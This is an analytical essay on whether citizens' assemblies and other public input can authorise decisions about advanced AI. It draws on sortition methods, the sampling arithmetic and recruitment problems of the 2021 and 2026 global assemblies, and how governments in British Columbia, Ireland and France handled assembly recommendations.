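# Citizens' assemblies and public input as authority for decisions about advanced AI

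## What deliberative mini-publics are and what authorising a decision means

A deliberative mini-public is a group of people, chosen by lottery to resemble a wider population, who learn about a public question, discuss it and give a judgment. The citizens' assembly is the best-known form. Classical Athens filled most of its public offices by lot, a practice called sortition. The modern revival of sortition began in the 1980s and sped up after 2010. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, collected close to 300 examples, on subjects from urban planning to health, for *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*.

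Since 2022 AI developers, governments and campaigners have applied the same method, along with looser kinds of consultation, to decisions about advanced AI, such as how a chatbot should answer, which uses the law should allow and how fast companies should build more capable systems. Some of them want the public to decide, as well as to give good advice. The Collective Intelligence Project, which develops new ways of governing technology, titled its founding statement on the subject *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*. Whether a hundred strangers can decide for everyone else is a separate question from whether they answer sensibly, and it depends on some distinctions that the word "democratic" tends to blur.

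### How a mini-public works

Organisers start by inviting a large random sample of the population, usually 10,000 to 30,000 people, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026). Distributing the invitations can take careful planning. For example, the organisers of a German assembly on nutrition wanted to send 20,000 letters to at most 80 municipalities and still give every resident of the country an equal chance of getting one (*City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, 2025).

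Typically only 2 to 5 per cent of people invited to join a citizens' assembly respond, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021), and those who accept differ from the wider public. Climate Assembly UK, which the House of Commons commissioned in 2019, wrote to 30,000 households and found 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats. Ariel Procaccia, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, reports in Scientific American's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* that about 63 per cent of these volunteers had the highest level of education in the British system, compared with 27 per cent of the public, and that people worried about the climate were also overrepresented.

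A simple random draw from such a pool would reproduce its skew, so organisers hold a second lottery with quotas, called stratified selection. About 80 per cent of the UK population lives in urban areas, so the climate assembly reserved 88 seats for urban residents and 22 for rural ones. It set similar quotas for gender, age, region, education, ethnicity and views on climate change. Under these quotas, volunteers no longer have equal chances of selection. If education were the only quota, roughly 1,090 highly educated volunteers would compete for about 30 seats, a chance of under 3 per cent each, while the remaining 640 would compete for 80 seats, a chance of about one in eight.

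Volunteers' chances of selection cannot be perfectly equal, so Flanigan and colleagues wrote an algorithm that makes them as equal as the quotas allow. It builds a set of complete panels that each satisfy every quota, then assigns each panel a probability of being chosen so that the least favoured volunteer has the best chance possible. Some volunteers for the UK climate assembly had less than a 0.03 per cent chance of a seat under the older method, which filled seats one at a time, while the newer one guarantees everybody at least 2.6 per cent. Many different lotteries produce the same individual chances, however, and details of the software determine which one is used. To address this, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, give every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being chosen, which is equivalent to drawing whole panels at random until one meets the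 quotas.

No selection algorithm can correct for what the quotas leave out. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) compared several ways of drawing panels of 40 and checked how well each reproduced the spread of concern about climate change. Quotas on seven demographic traits did no better than a random draw. Adding a quota on political alignment reduced the error by about 3 per cent, while a quota on climate concern itself reduced it by about 62 per cent. Organisers can set such a quota only for opinions they think to ask about beforehand, and no quota changes the fact that every member volunteered.

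Once the panel exists, its members have to learn the subject. Under the OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making*, the organisers phrase the task as a neutral question in plain language and give members a wide range of evidence. Members hear and question experts and advocates, including some they choose themselves. Skilled facilitators alternate small-group discussions with sessions of the whole panel so that everyone has a chance to speak. The OECD asks for at least four full days in person, and for a co-ordinating team at arm's length from the commissioning authority to have the final say on the process. Practice varies a good deal. Kyi and colleagues describe assemblies of about 100 people who deliberate for some 20 days, and citizens' councils of 15 who meet for a day or two.

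At the end the members draft recommendations in their own words, and usually vote on them. Kyi and colleagues note that organisers often pass on only the proposals with more than 75 per cent support. That bar is fairly easy to clear, since in one study they cite, three quarters of proposed policies had agreement rates above 90 per cent. Such high agreement may come from good discussion, but it may also come from having like-minded volunteers or from redrafting a sentence until nobody objects to it. In the sequence that the OECD's *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox* sets out, the public authority then answers each recommendation and gives its reasons. The authority has a duty to reply, but it can reject the recommendations.

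### Assemblies, polls and surveys

Processes called public input differ in whether organisers select participants by lottery and whether participants discuss the question with one another.

| Process | Selection by lottery | Discussion among members | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Yes, with quotas | Yes, over several sessions | Written recommendations that the members agree |
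| Deliberative poll | Yes | Yes, often over a weekend | Answers to the same survey before and after |
| Alignment assembly | Sometimes | Sometimes | Anything from a ranked list of worries to principles for a model |
| Preference survey | Sometimes | No | People's answers as they stand |

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. A random sample answers a survey, receives balanced briefing materials, spends a weekend in moderated small groups and in sessions with competing experts, and then answers the same survey again. Participants do not agree on a joint text. The changes in opinion can be large. At a 2011 poll in South Korea, support for the country having nuclear weapons fell from 53 to 34 per cent. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the changes as representing the conclusions the whole public would reach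 if it had the chance to become better informed. The whole public never goes through this process, so the claim depends on the sample resembling the public and on the weekend causing the change. Many organisers test whether the weekend caused the change by giving both surveys to a control group of similar people who do not attend.

"Alignment assembly" is a looser term. The Collective Intelligence Project coined it for its 2023 pilots, which it called assemblies "because they assemble regular people". That implies neither a lottery nor a debate. One pilot listed in the project's *Alignment Assemblies* gathered opinions from participants in the White House's Summit for Democracy, who were not a random sample. Another used a wikisurvey, a questionnaire to which respondents can add statements for others to rate, and produced a ranked list of the risks that most concerned the US public. OpenAI,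 the partner in that pilot, tagged its article about the work, Andresen's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (2023), "Democratic Inputs to AI". Kyi and colleagues cite the alignment assemblies held with OpenAI and Anthropic as precedents for mini-publics in technology policy. But much of what developers call democratic input lacks the lottery, the discussion or both.

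A good survey resembles the population more closely than an assembly does, because its sample is larger. If a population is evenly split on a question, 95 in 100 random samples of 1,000 people will measure the split to within about 3 points. That margin grows to about 10 points for samples of 100 people and 15 for samples of 40. DemocracySpot's *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens' assemblies and similar innovations* (2023) lists sample size, sampling error and non-response among the main weaknesses of assemblies, and warns that small numbers make non-response worse. But a survey cannot show what people would think after hearing the objections, which is a serious gap for a subject as unfamiliar as the training of AI models.

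### Legitimacy, advice, authorisation and consent

A decision has perceived legitimacy if people believe the decision-maker has the right to make it, and normative legitimacy if the decision-maker actually has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the sociologist Max Weber defined legitimacy by belief. For the philosopher Joseph Raz, a legitimate authority actually has the right to rule, while a merely effective one only claims it. A survey can measure perceived legitimacy but can't establish normative legitimacy, since the public may trust a panel whose organisers presented one-sided evidence, or distrust one whose organisers did everything properly.

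Advice, authorisation and consent are also distinct. Suppose twelve households own a block of flats with a leaking roof, and they choose three households by lot to study the builders' quotes. If the three recommend a builder, they have given advice, which the owners may ignore. If the owners voted beforehand that the three would choose and everyone would pay, the vote authorised the three, and their choice binds even a household that preferred another builder. If the builder also wants to store his tools in the spare room of one flat, he needs the consent of the person who lives there, who can refuse whatever the other eleven households think.

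In this story the vote, not the lottery, authorised the three people chosen. If the owners had drawn the names without voting first, the three would have resembled the block just as well but bound no one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes authorisation, the processes by which representatives acquire the capacity to act for others, from descriptive representation, the degree to which they resemble those they represent. Some theorists treat a lottery as a way of authorising representatives, but someone must still have given it that power. A panel that tells an AI company it may proceed can also pass on only a right that somebody gave the panel. Thomas Hobbes distinguished advising from ruling in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, where he wrote that law is "not Counsell, but Command".

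Consent is more demanding than either. It must be voluntary and come from the person whom it will bind or whose rights are at stake. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, excludes agreement obtained through coercion, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage. Medicine works on this basis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the constitutional right to privacy in the United States obliges the government to honour a patient's refusal of care. A panel of other patients could not override that refusal.

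Kyi and colleagues propose "collective consent" to data collection, in which a randomly selected assembly would accept, refuse or set conditions on behalf of everyone affected. Their reason is practical, since nobody can ask every passer-by about a street camera or every author about a training set. But people outside the assembly who object have had no chance to refuse. In the ordinary sense of the words, the assembly would therefore authorise the data collection, if a law gave it the power to do so, rather than consent to it for them. Political theorists disagree about whether a mini-public should have such power. Cristina Lafont argues against asking citizens to defer to one, while Hélène Landemore favours lawmaking by lot.

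### Three kinds of decision about AI

People have sought public input on three kinds of decisions, which differ in who can make them and how easy they are to reverse.

One kind of decision is about how a model should behave, such as whether it should offer an opinion on abortion when a user asks for one. The developer settles these questions in its model rules, a document that Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec. In its notice for *In Conversation with Collective Intelligence Project* (2023), OpenAI said that diverse perspectives reflecting the public interest should shape these decisions. A developer can take such advice without anyone's permission, and if the advice turns out badly, it can rewrite the rules for the next model.

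Another kind of decision concerns how governments should regulate AI products and where people should deploy them, such as whether the police may use face recognition or whether an employer must tell applicants that software rejected them. A body with authority over these decisions usually exists already. A legislature can adopt, amend or drop an assembly's recommendations. Its laws bind people within its jurisdiction, and a later legislature can repeal them.

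The remaining kind of decision, whether to build more capable systems at all and how fast, is the hardest to authorise because no single body controls it. The Collective Intelligence Project names AI labs, their suppliers of hardware and computing power, their investors and policymakers as having power over the direction of development, and most of them are unelected. The effects would reach everyone, including people in countries without a leading AI company, who cannot vote in the countries that have one. A national assembly could at best speak for one nation, and only 3 per cent of the deliberative processes that the OECD collected were international. Some campaigners have therefore proposed a global assembly on the pace of AI.

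Then there is the matter of undoing it. The owners in the block of flats can sack their three neighbours and hire another builder. Most authority works like that, and the chance to correct a mistake later is part of what makes it tolerable to be outvoted now. Some results of building more capable AI would leave no such chance. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies, and a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity would leave few people to revise anything. Delay has permanent costs as well, if a slower pace means that a treatment arrives too late for people who are ill today. So an assembly that chose caution would also be imposing something on outsiders that they could not get back. (The publication of weights shows too that the three kinds overlap, since it is on its face a decision about deployment.)

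### Four questions to ask of any process

A description of who was sampled covers which population the organisers wrote to, what share replied, what quotas were used, and whether there was a lottery. A panel may be an excellent sample of Americans and still include no one else the decision affects.

Agenda control is the power to set a panel's question and options and to choose its briefing material and experts. A panel that may discuss only how to introduce an AI system cannot recommend against introducing it. At worst, the commissioner has already picked a policy and uses the panel to make it look popular, a practice that critics call citizenwashing.

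Uptake is whether the commissioning body adopted the recommendations, diluted them, rejected them with reasons or let them drop. Uptake is easy to overstate because a company that adopts a recommendation may have planned to do the same thing anyway.

A recommendation is binding only where a rule or prior commitment obliges someone to carry it out, and only as far as that obligation extends. A government that promises a referendum on whatever an assembly proposes has committed to holding a vote but not to enacting the proposal, and its promise binds no one in other countries.

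## The global assemblies of 2021 and 2026: selecting a sample of the world

Civil society groups have twice convened a citizens' assembly for the whole world, on the climate in 2021 and on food and climate in 2026. Neither discussed AI, but an assembly on the pace of AI development would also need a hundred or so people to represent everyone alive. It might also have no one to commission it. Mellier and Wilson (2023), in *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, explain that a national assembly normally gets its mandate from a politician or a parliament, whereas nobody is in charge of global governance. The 2021 assembly, which they helped to organise, began without a mandate.

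### The 2021 assembly

There is no list of everyone in the world to draw names from, and national lists have gaps. According to Participedia, an online database of public participation projects, censuses and electoral registers tend to miss refugees, nomads and homeless people. The organisers therefore drew places first, then people. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, they picked 100 points on the globe by lottery on 24 June 2021, using NASA data on population density to give crowded areas a better chance. China and India got 18 points each and the United States got five. The other 59 fell in 46 countries and territories.

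The organisers then looked for a local organisation near each point, such as a library, sports club or faith group, to act as "community host". Each host was supposed to find four to six candidates within 200 kilometres, mostly by knocking on doors and talking to people in the street. Together, the hosts found 675 people. According to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, a second lottery picked the members on 27 September. It took one candidate from each point and used quotas so that the group matched the world on gender, age, education and attitude to climate change. Equality by Lot (2021), a blog about sortition, described the method as "both allotment and co-optation", because the hosts decided who could enter the second draw.

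The assembly's recorded make-up matched the world population very closely. Half the members were women, 70 per cent earned $10 a day or less, and 32 per cent did not think climate change was a global crisis, about the same share as in the world population. Global Assembly (2022), the organisers' own summary, gives the final number of members as 99, of whom 98 stayed to the end. They met on Zoom for 68 hours between 7 October and 18 December, mostly in groups of four to six. They spoke at least 13 languages, with English as the common language.

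Three organisations, one African and two European, coordinated the work with help from nine regional partners. They raised US$972,535, or nearly $10,000 a seat. Most of it came from the European Climate Foundation, the UK branch of the Calouste Gulbenkian Foundation, the Climate Emergency Collaboration Group and One Project, and the Scottish Government added £100,000. All the funders agreed to have no influence over the assembly.

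A committee of nine experts controlled the agenda. Its chair, Robert Watson, had led the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The committee chose the question, prepared the briefing booklet and picked the speakers for the first weeks. The question was how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way", which presupposed a crisis that about a third of the assembly members did not take for granted.

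Notetakers recorded comments in 20 breakout rooms, four editors merged them into a draft, and the rooms commented on the draft before everyone voted clause by clause. Every clause won a majority on the first vote, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*. In the final text, members called on governments to enforce the Paris Agreement, to put more of the burden on countries and companies with large historical emissions, to add a right to a healthy environment to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and to protect nature in law from ecocide (its large-scale destruction). In the preamble to the Global Assembly's *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth*, members wrote that a lottery had selected them "to represent the interests of the citizens". In their glossary, the organisers instead described members as representing only themselves while together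 approximating a sample of humanity. This seems the better description, since the world's citizens had not given the members any authority.

Members presented an interim draft on 1 November 2021 at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had endorsed the assembly, and it featured in five events in the area open only to accredited delegates. But these events were outside the negotiations, and no government had promised to answer the declaration. Mellier and Wilson write that "it is fair to assume that the impact was limited". The main evaluation, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), also found little evidence of influence on global climate policy. It attributes this partly to the breadth of the question, which led to general statements that matched no particular item under negotiation.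 The organisers, one of whom told the evaluators "We are governance people, not climate people", also knew more about running assemblies than about lobbying a climate conference.

### What the evaluators found

Curato and colleagues drew on 48 interviews, surveys of the members, and observation of the sessions. Nicole Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, her research centre was a founding partner, and the European Climate Foundation, which funded the assembly, also gave a small grant towards the evaluation. These ties are a reason to discount their praise a little, but hardly their many criticisms. They also sought out disadvantaged members to interview, so the hardships they describe may have been less common in the assembly as a whole.

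Recruitment was often much less random than the plan required. The rules called for at least two degrees of separation between host and candidate, but some members had met their hosts in language courses or worked with them, and others called them friends. Covid lockdowns ruled out door-knocking in many places, and a host in a Latin American city thought approaching strangers was too dangerous, saying that you had to find people "who are in your life". But people who already know the staff of a local charity probably differ from their neighbours in ways that quotas on age and schooling miss.

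Under authoritarian governments, hosts found it difficult to approach random people about an online political event. Regional partners in these countries took legal advice on how to pay the hosts, because official approval for such an activity could take at least a year. An assembly that claims to sample the world can't leave these countries out. China had 18 of the 100 seats, and Russia, Iran, Cuba and Syria had five more between them. It is hard to establish how freely their members spoke, because a transcript doesn't show whether someone kept quiet out of caution or had nothing to add. Caution may also stop people from volunteering, which would tilt the pool towards those on good terms with the authorities.

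Most of the members the evaluators interviewed had trouble with their internet connections. Some borrowed generators or travelled late at night to places with reliable electricity. One woman in South America took a motorbike 12 kilometres to the next village to join a session, then went back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Every member received $600, which some had to spend on equipment or a safe place to connect, while others simply joined from home on a laptop.

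About 64 per cent of members needed an interpreter, often the host. Interpreters waited for a pause and then tended to reduce a long contribution to a sentence. One South Asian member who understood Hindi noticed an interpreter giving his own opinion in place of the speaker's. English speakers could follow the experts and briefing material directly, and several other members felt that English speakers were more confident and dominated the conversation.

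Members learned a lot, and 97 per cent of those who answered the survey found the experience valuable. But many treated the assembly as a class, with the facilitators as teachers. A member from central Africa said they trusted only the experts and facilitators, and would not accept anything just because other members said it. Most expert testimony came as recorded video, so members could not question it. Politeness also limited discussion. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to bring up a Chinese-owned coal plant on their island but kept quiet to avoid offending a Chinese member. In the discussions of ecocide that the evaluators observed, members did not look closely at how such a law would work. Every first-round vote passed, but these problems make that weaker evidence of considered agreement than it appears.

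### The 2026 assembly

The second assembly opened on 17 January 2026 and kept the same basic method. The Coalition for a Global Citizens' Assembly, an alliance of governments and civil society groups, organised it and held the lottery of places in September 2025. The new lottery slightly favoured regions at risk from climate change. The 2021 draw had missed Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands, and Curato and colleagues had suggested guaranteeing the inclusion of places that suffer most from extreme weather. Hosts near each point recruited five to ten candidates, according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, and in early January an algorithm chose one from each place to balance gender, age, education and other traits. The 105 members came from 60 countries and territories. They met online for 14 three-hour sessions, ending on 14 March, for a total of 42 hours, compared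 with 68 in 2021.

The organisers asked what changes, "if any", people should make to how they grow, share and eat food, so that everyone has enough while the world deals with climate change. The words "if any" left members free to reject change, which the 2021 question had not done. Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action* presents the result, and Rich Wilson, one of the 2021 organisers, describes it in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026). Each call won at least 85 per cent support. Some are more specific than anything in the 2021 declaration, including a demand that at least three quarters of farm subsidies reward sustainable practice. Members also voted to protect forests and phase down industrial animal farming, and support for that position shifted by 29 percentage points during the assembly.

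The members changed their minds, but without a control group and a careful look at who picked the speakers, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the evidence, how much from the way it was selected, and how much from the people around them. The shift therefore does not prove, as Wilson takes it to, that with time and evidence "people get there by themselves".

The organisers want the calls to feed into the UN climate talks, and a coalition that includes Brazil, which presided over the 2025 talks, has endorsed the process. A "citizens' track" began alongside those talks, and Connected by Data (2026) and its partners have drawn on it in planning a similar track for the UN's discussions of AI. None of this obliges a government to reply, and Wilson himself writes that whether governments listen is "up to them".

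### The arithmetic of 100 seats

The world has about 8.2 billion people, so each member of a 100-person assembly represents about 82 million of them. The 2021 organisers hoped to hold a future assembly of 1,000, in which each member would represent about 8.2 million.

If the organisers draw 100 seats independently and in proportion to population, a country of 10 million people has a 10 in 8,200 chance of getting each seat. Its chance of getting none is (1 − 10/8,200)^100, or about 88.5 per cent. Much larger countries can also miss out. Japan and Mexico, each with more than 120 million people, got no point in the 2021 draw, while Singapore and Belgium got one each. With 1,000 seats, the country of 10 million would still have a 30 per cent chance of getting none. Lowering that to 5 per cent would take about 2,450 seats.

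The majority in a small sample can also differ from the majority in the population. If 55 per cent of the world supports an option, random samples of 100 people will contain 55 supporters on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. A sample with a majority against the option has at most 49 supporters, a little more than one standard deviation below the average. About 13 per cent of samples fall that low, and another 5 per cent are tied. In samples of 1,000, the average is 550 and the standard deviation is about 16, so a majority against the option is more than three standard deviations away and almost never occurs.

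Sampling error matters less when the vote is lopsided. If the world were evenly split, a random sample of 105 people would almost never show 85 per cent support, so chance can't account for the 2026 results. But the members formed their views together, over 42 hours with the same speakers and briefing material, and a different group with different speakers might have reached different conclusions. Holding a second assembly independently and comparing the results would help more than adding 900 people to this one.

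### Volunteers and selection algorithms

A larger sample does not reduce volunteer bias. Suppose 45 per cent of the world supports a proposal, and supporters are one and a half times as likely as opponents to accept an invitation. Supporters then make up about 55 per cent of the volunteers, or (0.45 × 1.5) / (0.45 × 1.5 + 0.55), so they are already a majority before the panel is drawn. A random panel drawn from these volunteers will usually back the proposal, and a larger panel will do so more reliably.

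| | 100 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| People per seat | 82 million | 8.2 million |
| Chance that a country of 10 million has no seat | 88.5% | 30% |
| Chance that an option with 55% support has a majority against it in a true random sample | 13% | 0.07% |
| Chance that a proposal with 45% support wins a majority because its supporters volunteer more readily | 82% | 99.9% |

Global Assembly's *About us* sets a goal of more than 10 million participants a year by 2030. Mellier and Wilson see "community assemblies", which anyone can organise and which about 1,300 people joined in 2021, as the way to reach such numbers. Ten million participants would make sampling error negligible, but if they all chose to take part, self-selection would still bias the sample.

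Quotas can correct the bias if the organisers know which trait makes people volunteer and how common it is in the population. In the example, a quota on opinion about the proposal would restore the true split of 45 to 55. A quota on age would leave supporters at about 55 per cent if they volunteered more readily than opponents at every age. The algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues published in Nature in 2021 evens out the volunteers' chances of selection, but it cannot make them resemble the people who declined. Even a quota on opinion corrects only the numbers on each side, since the opponents who agree to give up 68 hours may be milder or less busy than those who stay at home. Hertz Foundation's *Fairer Democracy*, a profile of Flanigan, mentions open design questions such as how many quotas to set, of which types, and how to replace a member who drops out.

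In a global assembly, an algorithm of this kind is even more limited, because it can choose only from the candidates whom the hosts put forward. In 2021 a candidate's chance of being chosen in the final draw averaged about one in seven. Nobody can calculate the chance of becoming a candidate, which depended on living near one of the points and on how the host recruited. The rule of one member per place makes chances more uneven still. If the group is short of older women with little schooling and a host has found one, she will probably be chosen, which rules out the other candidates from that place.

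### A range of reasons

Defenders of small assemblies can answer that an assembly is meant to bring together people's different reasons so that its members and others can weigh them, not to serve as an opinion poll, and that a hundred people may be enough for this. If 3 per cent of the world holds some view, a random sample of 100 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one person who holds it. The political theorist John Dryzek, an early proponent of a global assembly, adds in his foreword to the report by Curato and colleagues that such an assembly should be compared with the alternatives, such as haphazard UN consultations and campaign groups dominated by the global North.

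But a person with a rare view has to voice it, and the other members have to hear it. Members spent most of their time in groups of about five, and a group of that size has only a 14 per cent chance of including someone with a view that 3 per cent of people hold. The evidence from 2021 weakens the defence more than this calculation does. Curato and colleagues compared what members said in their groups with the positions in the worldwide debate on climate change. Most contributions assumed that existing economic and political systems could solve the problem. Fundamental criticism of capitalism was missing, and so was climate denial, even though a third of the members had said that climate change was not a global crisis. Members said little about adapting to a warmer climate, although most of those interviewed had lived through severe effects of climate change.

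The expert committee's discussions had similar gaps. The committee had chosen to focus on what could be done within five years and put aside degrowth, the idea that rich economies should shrink. Curato and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, but it is plausible. If it is right, a wider choice of briefing material and speakers would have widened the range of reasons more than a larger or better sample would have.

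If the purpose of an assembly is to supply reasons, its votes do not show how many people in the world agree, and its organisers cannot present 85 per cent support among the members as the wish of humanity. Each recommendation has to persuade on its merits, as it would if a university or a charity had written it. There is also no special reason to allocate seats by population. Organisers who wanted the widest range of arguments would look for people with unusual views or with the most to lose, and the 2026 lottery took a small step in that direction by favouring threatened regions. An assembly defended on these grounds may be well worth consulting, but its supporters cannot also claim that it has decided anything for the people who were not in it.

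## Ireland, France, British Columbia and Taiwan: what governments did with the results

A national or provincial government can promise in advance what it will do with an assembly's answer, which nobody could do for the two global assemblies. British Columbia promised a referendum, and Ireland promised a reply from the government. The French president promised to pass proposals on "without filter", while Taiwan's digital ministry promised only to take the results into account. The outcomes depended heavily on these promises and on whether those who made them had the power to keep them.

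### British Columbia: a referendum with a high bar

In 2001 the Liberal party won British Columbia's provincial election after promising a citizens' assembly on the voting system. Each district elected one member, the candidate with the most votes. In 1996 the party with the most votes across the province had lost the election, and in 2001 the opposition won 42 per cent of the vote but only two of the 79 seats. Gordon Gibson, a former party leader, planned the assembly with the new government and experts on electoral reform, according to the ACE Project, an online library on elections.

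British Columbia's government committed to a referendum before the assembly's members met. According to a witness whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca, a record of Canadian parliamentary debates, the commitment applied if the assembly recommended a change and settled on a single alternative. The provincial legislature unanimously approved the terms of reference and the conditions for the referendum.

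The technical volume of the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Making Every Vote Count* (2004) describes how members were selected. Staff posted letters to 23,034 people drawn at random from the voters list, and about 7 per cent (1,715) replied. Staff invited 1,441 of these to local meetings, and 964 came. Fifty withdrew after hearing what the work involved, and staff then drew the names of one man and one woman from each district out of envelopes. The draw produced almost no Aboriginal members, so the chair obtained two extra seats and filled them with a separate draw. This brought the assembly to 161 people, including the chair. People aged 56 to 70 held 28 per cent of the seats but made up 17 per cent of the adult population. Only one member withdrew in eleven months.

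Members of the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform spent the first months of 2004 learning about electoral systems, then held 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions. In October they chose the single transferable vote over a mixed system by 123 votes to 31, then voted 146 to 7 to recommend it. Under the single transferable vote, each district elects several members and voters rank the candidates. Votes that a candidate doesn't need to win, and votes for candidates who drop out, move to the voters' next choices. In the main volume of their report, the members wrote, "The next decision belongs to all British Columbians," and printed the question that voters would answer on 17 May 2005.

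About 57.7 per cent of voters said yes, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts. But the government required both a majority in at least 60 per cent of the districts and 60 per cent of the vote overall. The proposal easily met the first condition but missed the second by just over two points, so the old system stayed. The 60 per cent rule was set before the vote, since *The BC Citizens' Assembly*, Ratner's account written beforehand, already mentions it. One can reasonably argue for requiring more than a bare majority to change election rules, but the people who set this threshold had all won their seats under the existing ones.

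The members also supported the proposal far more than the public did, with about 95 per cent of those who voted backing it. They may have learned something in eleven months that other voters had no chance to learn. Participedia mentions polls in which voters remained uninformed about the technical side of electoral systems, despite efforts by the government and the assembly. People willing to spend most of a year studying electoral reform may also be more inclined to favour it. Public support later fell. In a second referendum in 2009, with the same threshold, only 39 per cent voted for the single transferable vote, and in a 2018 postal referendum voters again kept the existing system. *Toward a Stronger Democracy in BC* (2025), from the legislature's Special Committee on Democratic and Electoral Reform, returned to the subject twenty-one years after the assembly reported.

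### Ireland: parliament in the middle

In Ireland only a referendum can change the constitution, and only parliament can call one, so politicians must approve an assembly's proposed amendment before voters can decide on it. When parliament set up the Citizens' Assembly in July 2016, it resolved that a committee would consider the recommendations on abortion. It also resolved that the government would respond to every recommendation and give a date for any referendum it accepted, but it did not guarantee that a referendum would be held.

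A polling company recruited the assembly's 99 members, and a judge, Mary Laffoy, chaired it. The assembly spent five weekends on the Eighth Amendment, a 1983 constitutional clause that gave a foetus and the pregnant woman an equal right to life and so banned nearly all abortions. In April 2017, 87 per cent of the members who voted said that the clause should not stay as it was, and 57 per cent wanted to replace it with one giving parliament explicit power to legislate on abortion. Members also voted on what the law should allow, and 64 per cent favoured abortion for any reason, most of them with a limit of 12 or 22 weeks.

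Many politicians had expected the assembly's recommendations to be more cautious. A committee of both houses of parliament took evidence from September to December 2017 and accepted the main ones, which were to repeal the clause and allow abortion on request up to 12 weeks. It rejected the assembly's proposal to allow later abortions for foetal abnormalities that are not fatal. The government published an outline of the law it meant to pass, so voters knew roughly what would follow a yes vote. In the referendum on 25 May 2018, 66.4 per cent voted yes on a turnout of 64 per cent. Parliament passed the law in December, and services began in January 2019.

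The assembly's 64 per cent vote and the public's 66.4 per cent vote were on different questions, so their closeness does not show that the sample predicted the nation's decision. The members voted on abortion without restriction as to reasons, and the public voted on whether parliament could legislate. The assembly was also not the only cause of the change. Campaigners had pressed for it for decades, and polls showed majorities for some liberalisation before the members met. The assembly's clearest contribution was a specific proposal that a cautious parliament could take up without having to devise it.

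An earlier Irish body had already shown that voters do not always accept an assembly's recommendations. The Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014, made up of 66 citizens and 33 politicians, recommended same-sex marriage and a lower minimum age for presidential candidates. In referendums held on the same day in May 2015, 62 per cent of voters approved same-sex marriage and 73 per cent rejected the lower age.

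The referendums of March 2024 went worse still. They grew out of another assembly of 99 citizens, on gender equality, which reported in 2021. Its members wanted three constitutional changes:

- an explicit guarantee of gender equality and non-discrimination;
- protection for family life that was not limited to families based on marriage;
- the replacement of a clause about women's duties in the home with one obliging the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care, in the home and in the wider community.

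The government dropped the guarantee of equality. Its care amendment said the state would "strive" to support care within families, which weakened the obligation and left out the wider community. Its family amendment would have extended protection to "durable relationships" without defining them. Turnout was 44 per cent, and about 74 per cent of voters rejected the care amendment and 68 per cent rejected the family amendment.

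Supporters of assemblies can fairly say that the public never voted on what the members recommended. Some disability campaigners opposed the care amendment because they thought "strive" was too weak a commitment. But other opponents wanted to keep the constitution's reference to mothers, and stronger wording would hardly have won them over. The family amendment was much closer to the assembly's recommendation than the care amendment, and it still lost by two to one. The changes in wording may explain part of the defeat on care, but they cannot explain both results.

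### France: a promise without the power to keep it

President Emmanuel Macron announced the Citizens' Convention for Climate in April 2019, after months of protest by the Yellow Vests, a movement that began with anger at a fuel tax. The organisers generated 250,000 telephone numbers at random and used quotas on six traits to choose 150 members and 40 substitutes from the people who answered. The government set the members' task, which was to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice".

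The members met in seven official sessions between October 2019 and June 2020, with lawyers available to turn their ideas into legal text. They adopted 149 proposals, grouped into bundles that mostly received over 90 per cent support, and rejected only one, a 28-hour working week without loss of pay. Some ideas, such as making ecocide a crime, came from the members rather than the experts' agenda.

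Macron had said that the proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations, but nobody settled what "without filter" meant. He could arrange for parliament to debate the assembly's text as written, because his government drafts most bills, but he could not make parliament pass it. Assembly members who had understood the phrase as a promise of results had some reason to feel cheated. Despite his promise, Macron then rejected three proposals (a 4 per cent tax on dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and a change to the preamble of the constitution) and accepted the other 146.

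The bill that followed in early 2021 weakened many of these proposals. The members had proposed ending domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours. The government lowered the limit to two and a half hours, which spared most routes. Macron said that a text was not the Bible or the Koran just because 150 citizens had written it. A much amended version of the bill became law in August 2021.

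How much of the convention's work survived depends on how one counts. One estimate put about 40 per cent of the proposals in the bill. Reporterre, an environmental news site, counted only proposals adopted unchanged and found about 10 per cent. Ministers included partial adoption and action outside the bill, and claimed more than half. All these counts treat a label on food packaging and a national programme of home renovation as one proposal each, so none measures the effect on emissions, which is what the government had asked about. When the members reconvened in February 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10, and the likelihood that its decisions would bring France near the target 2.5 out of 10.

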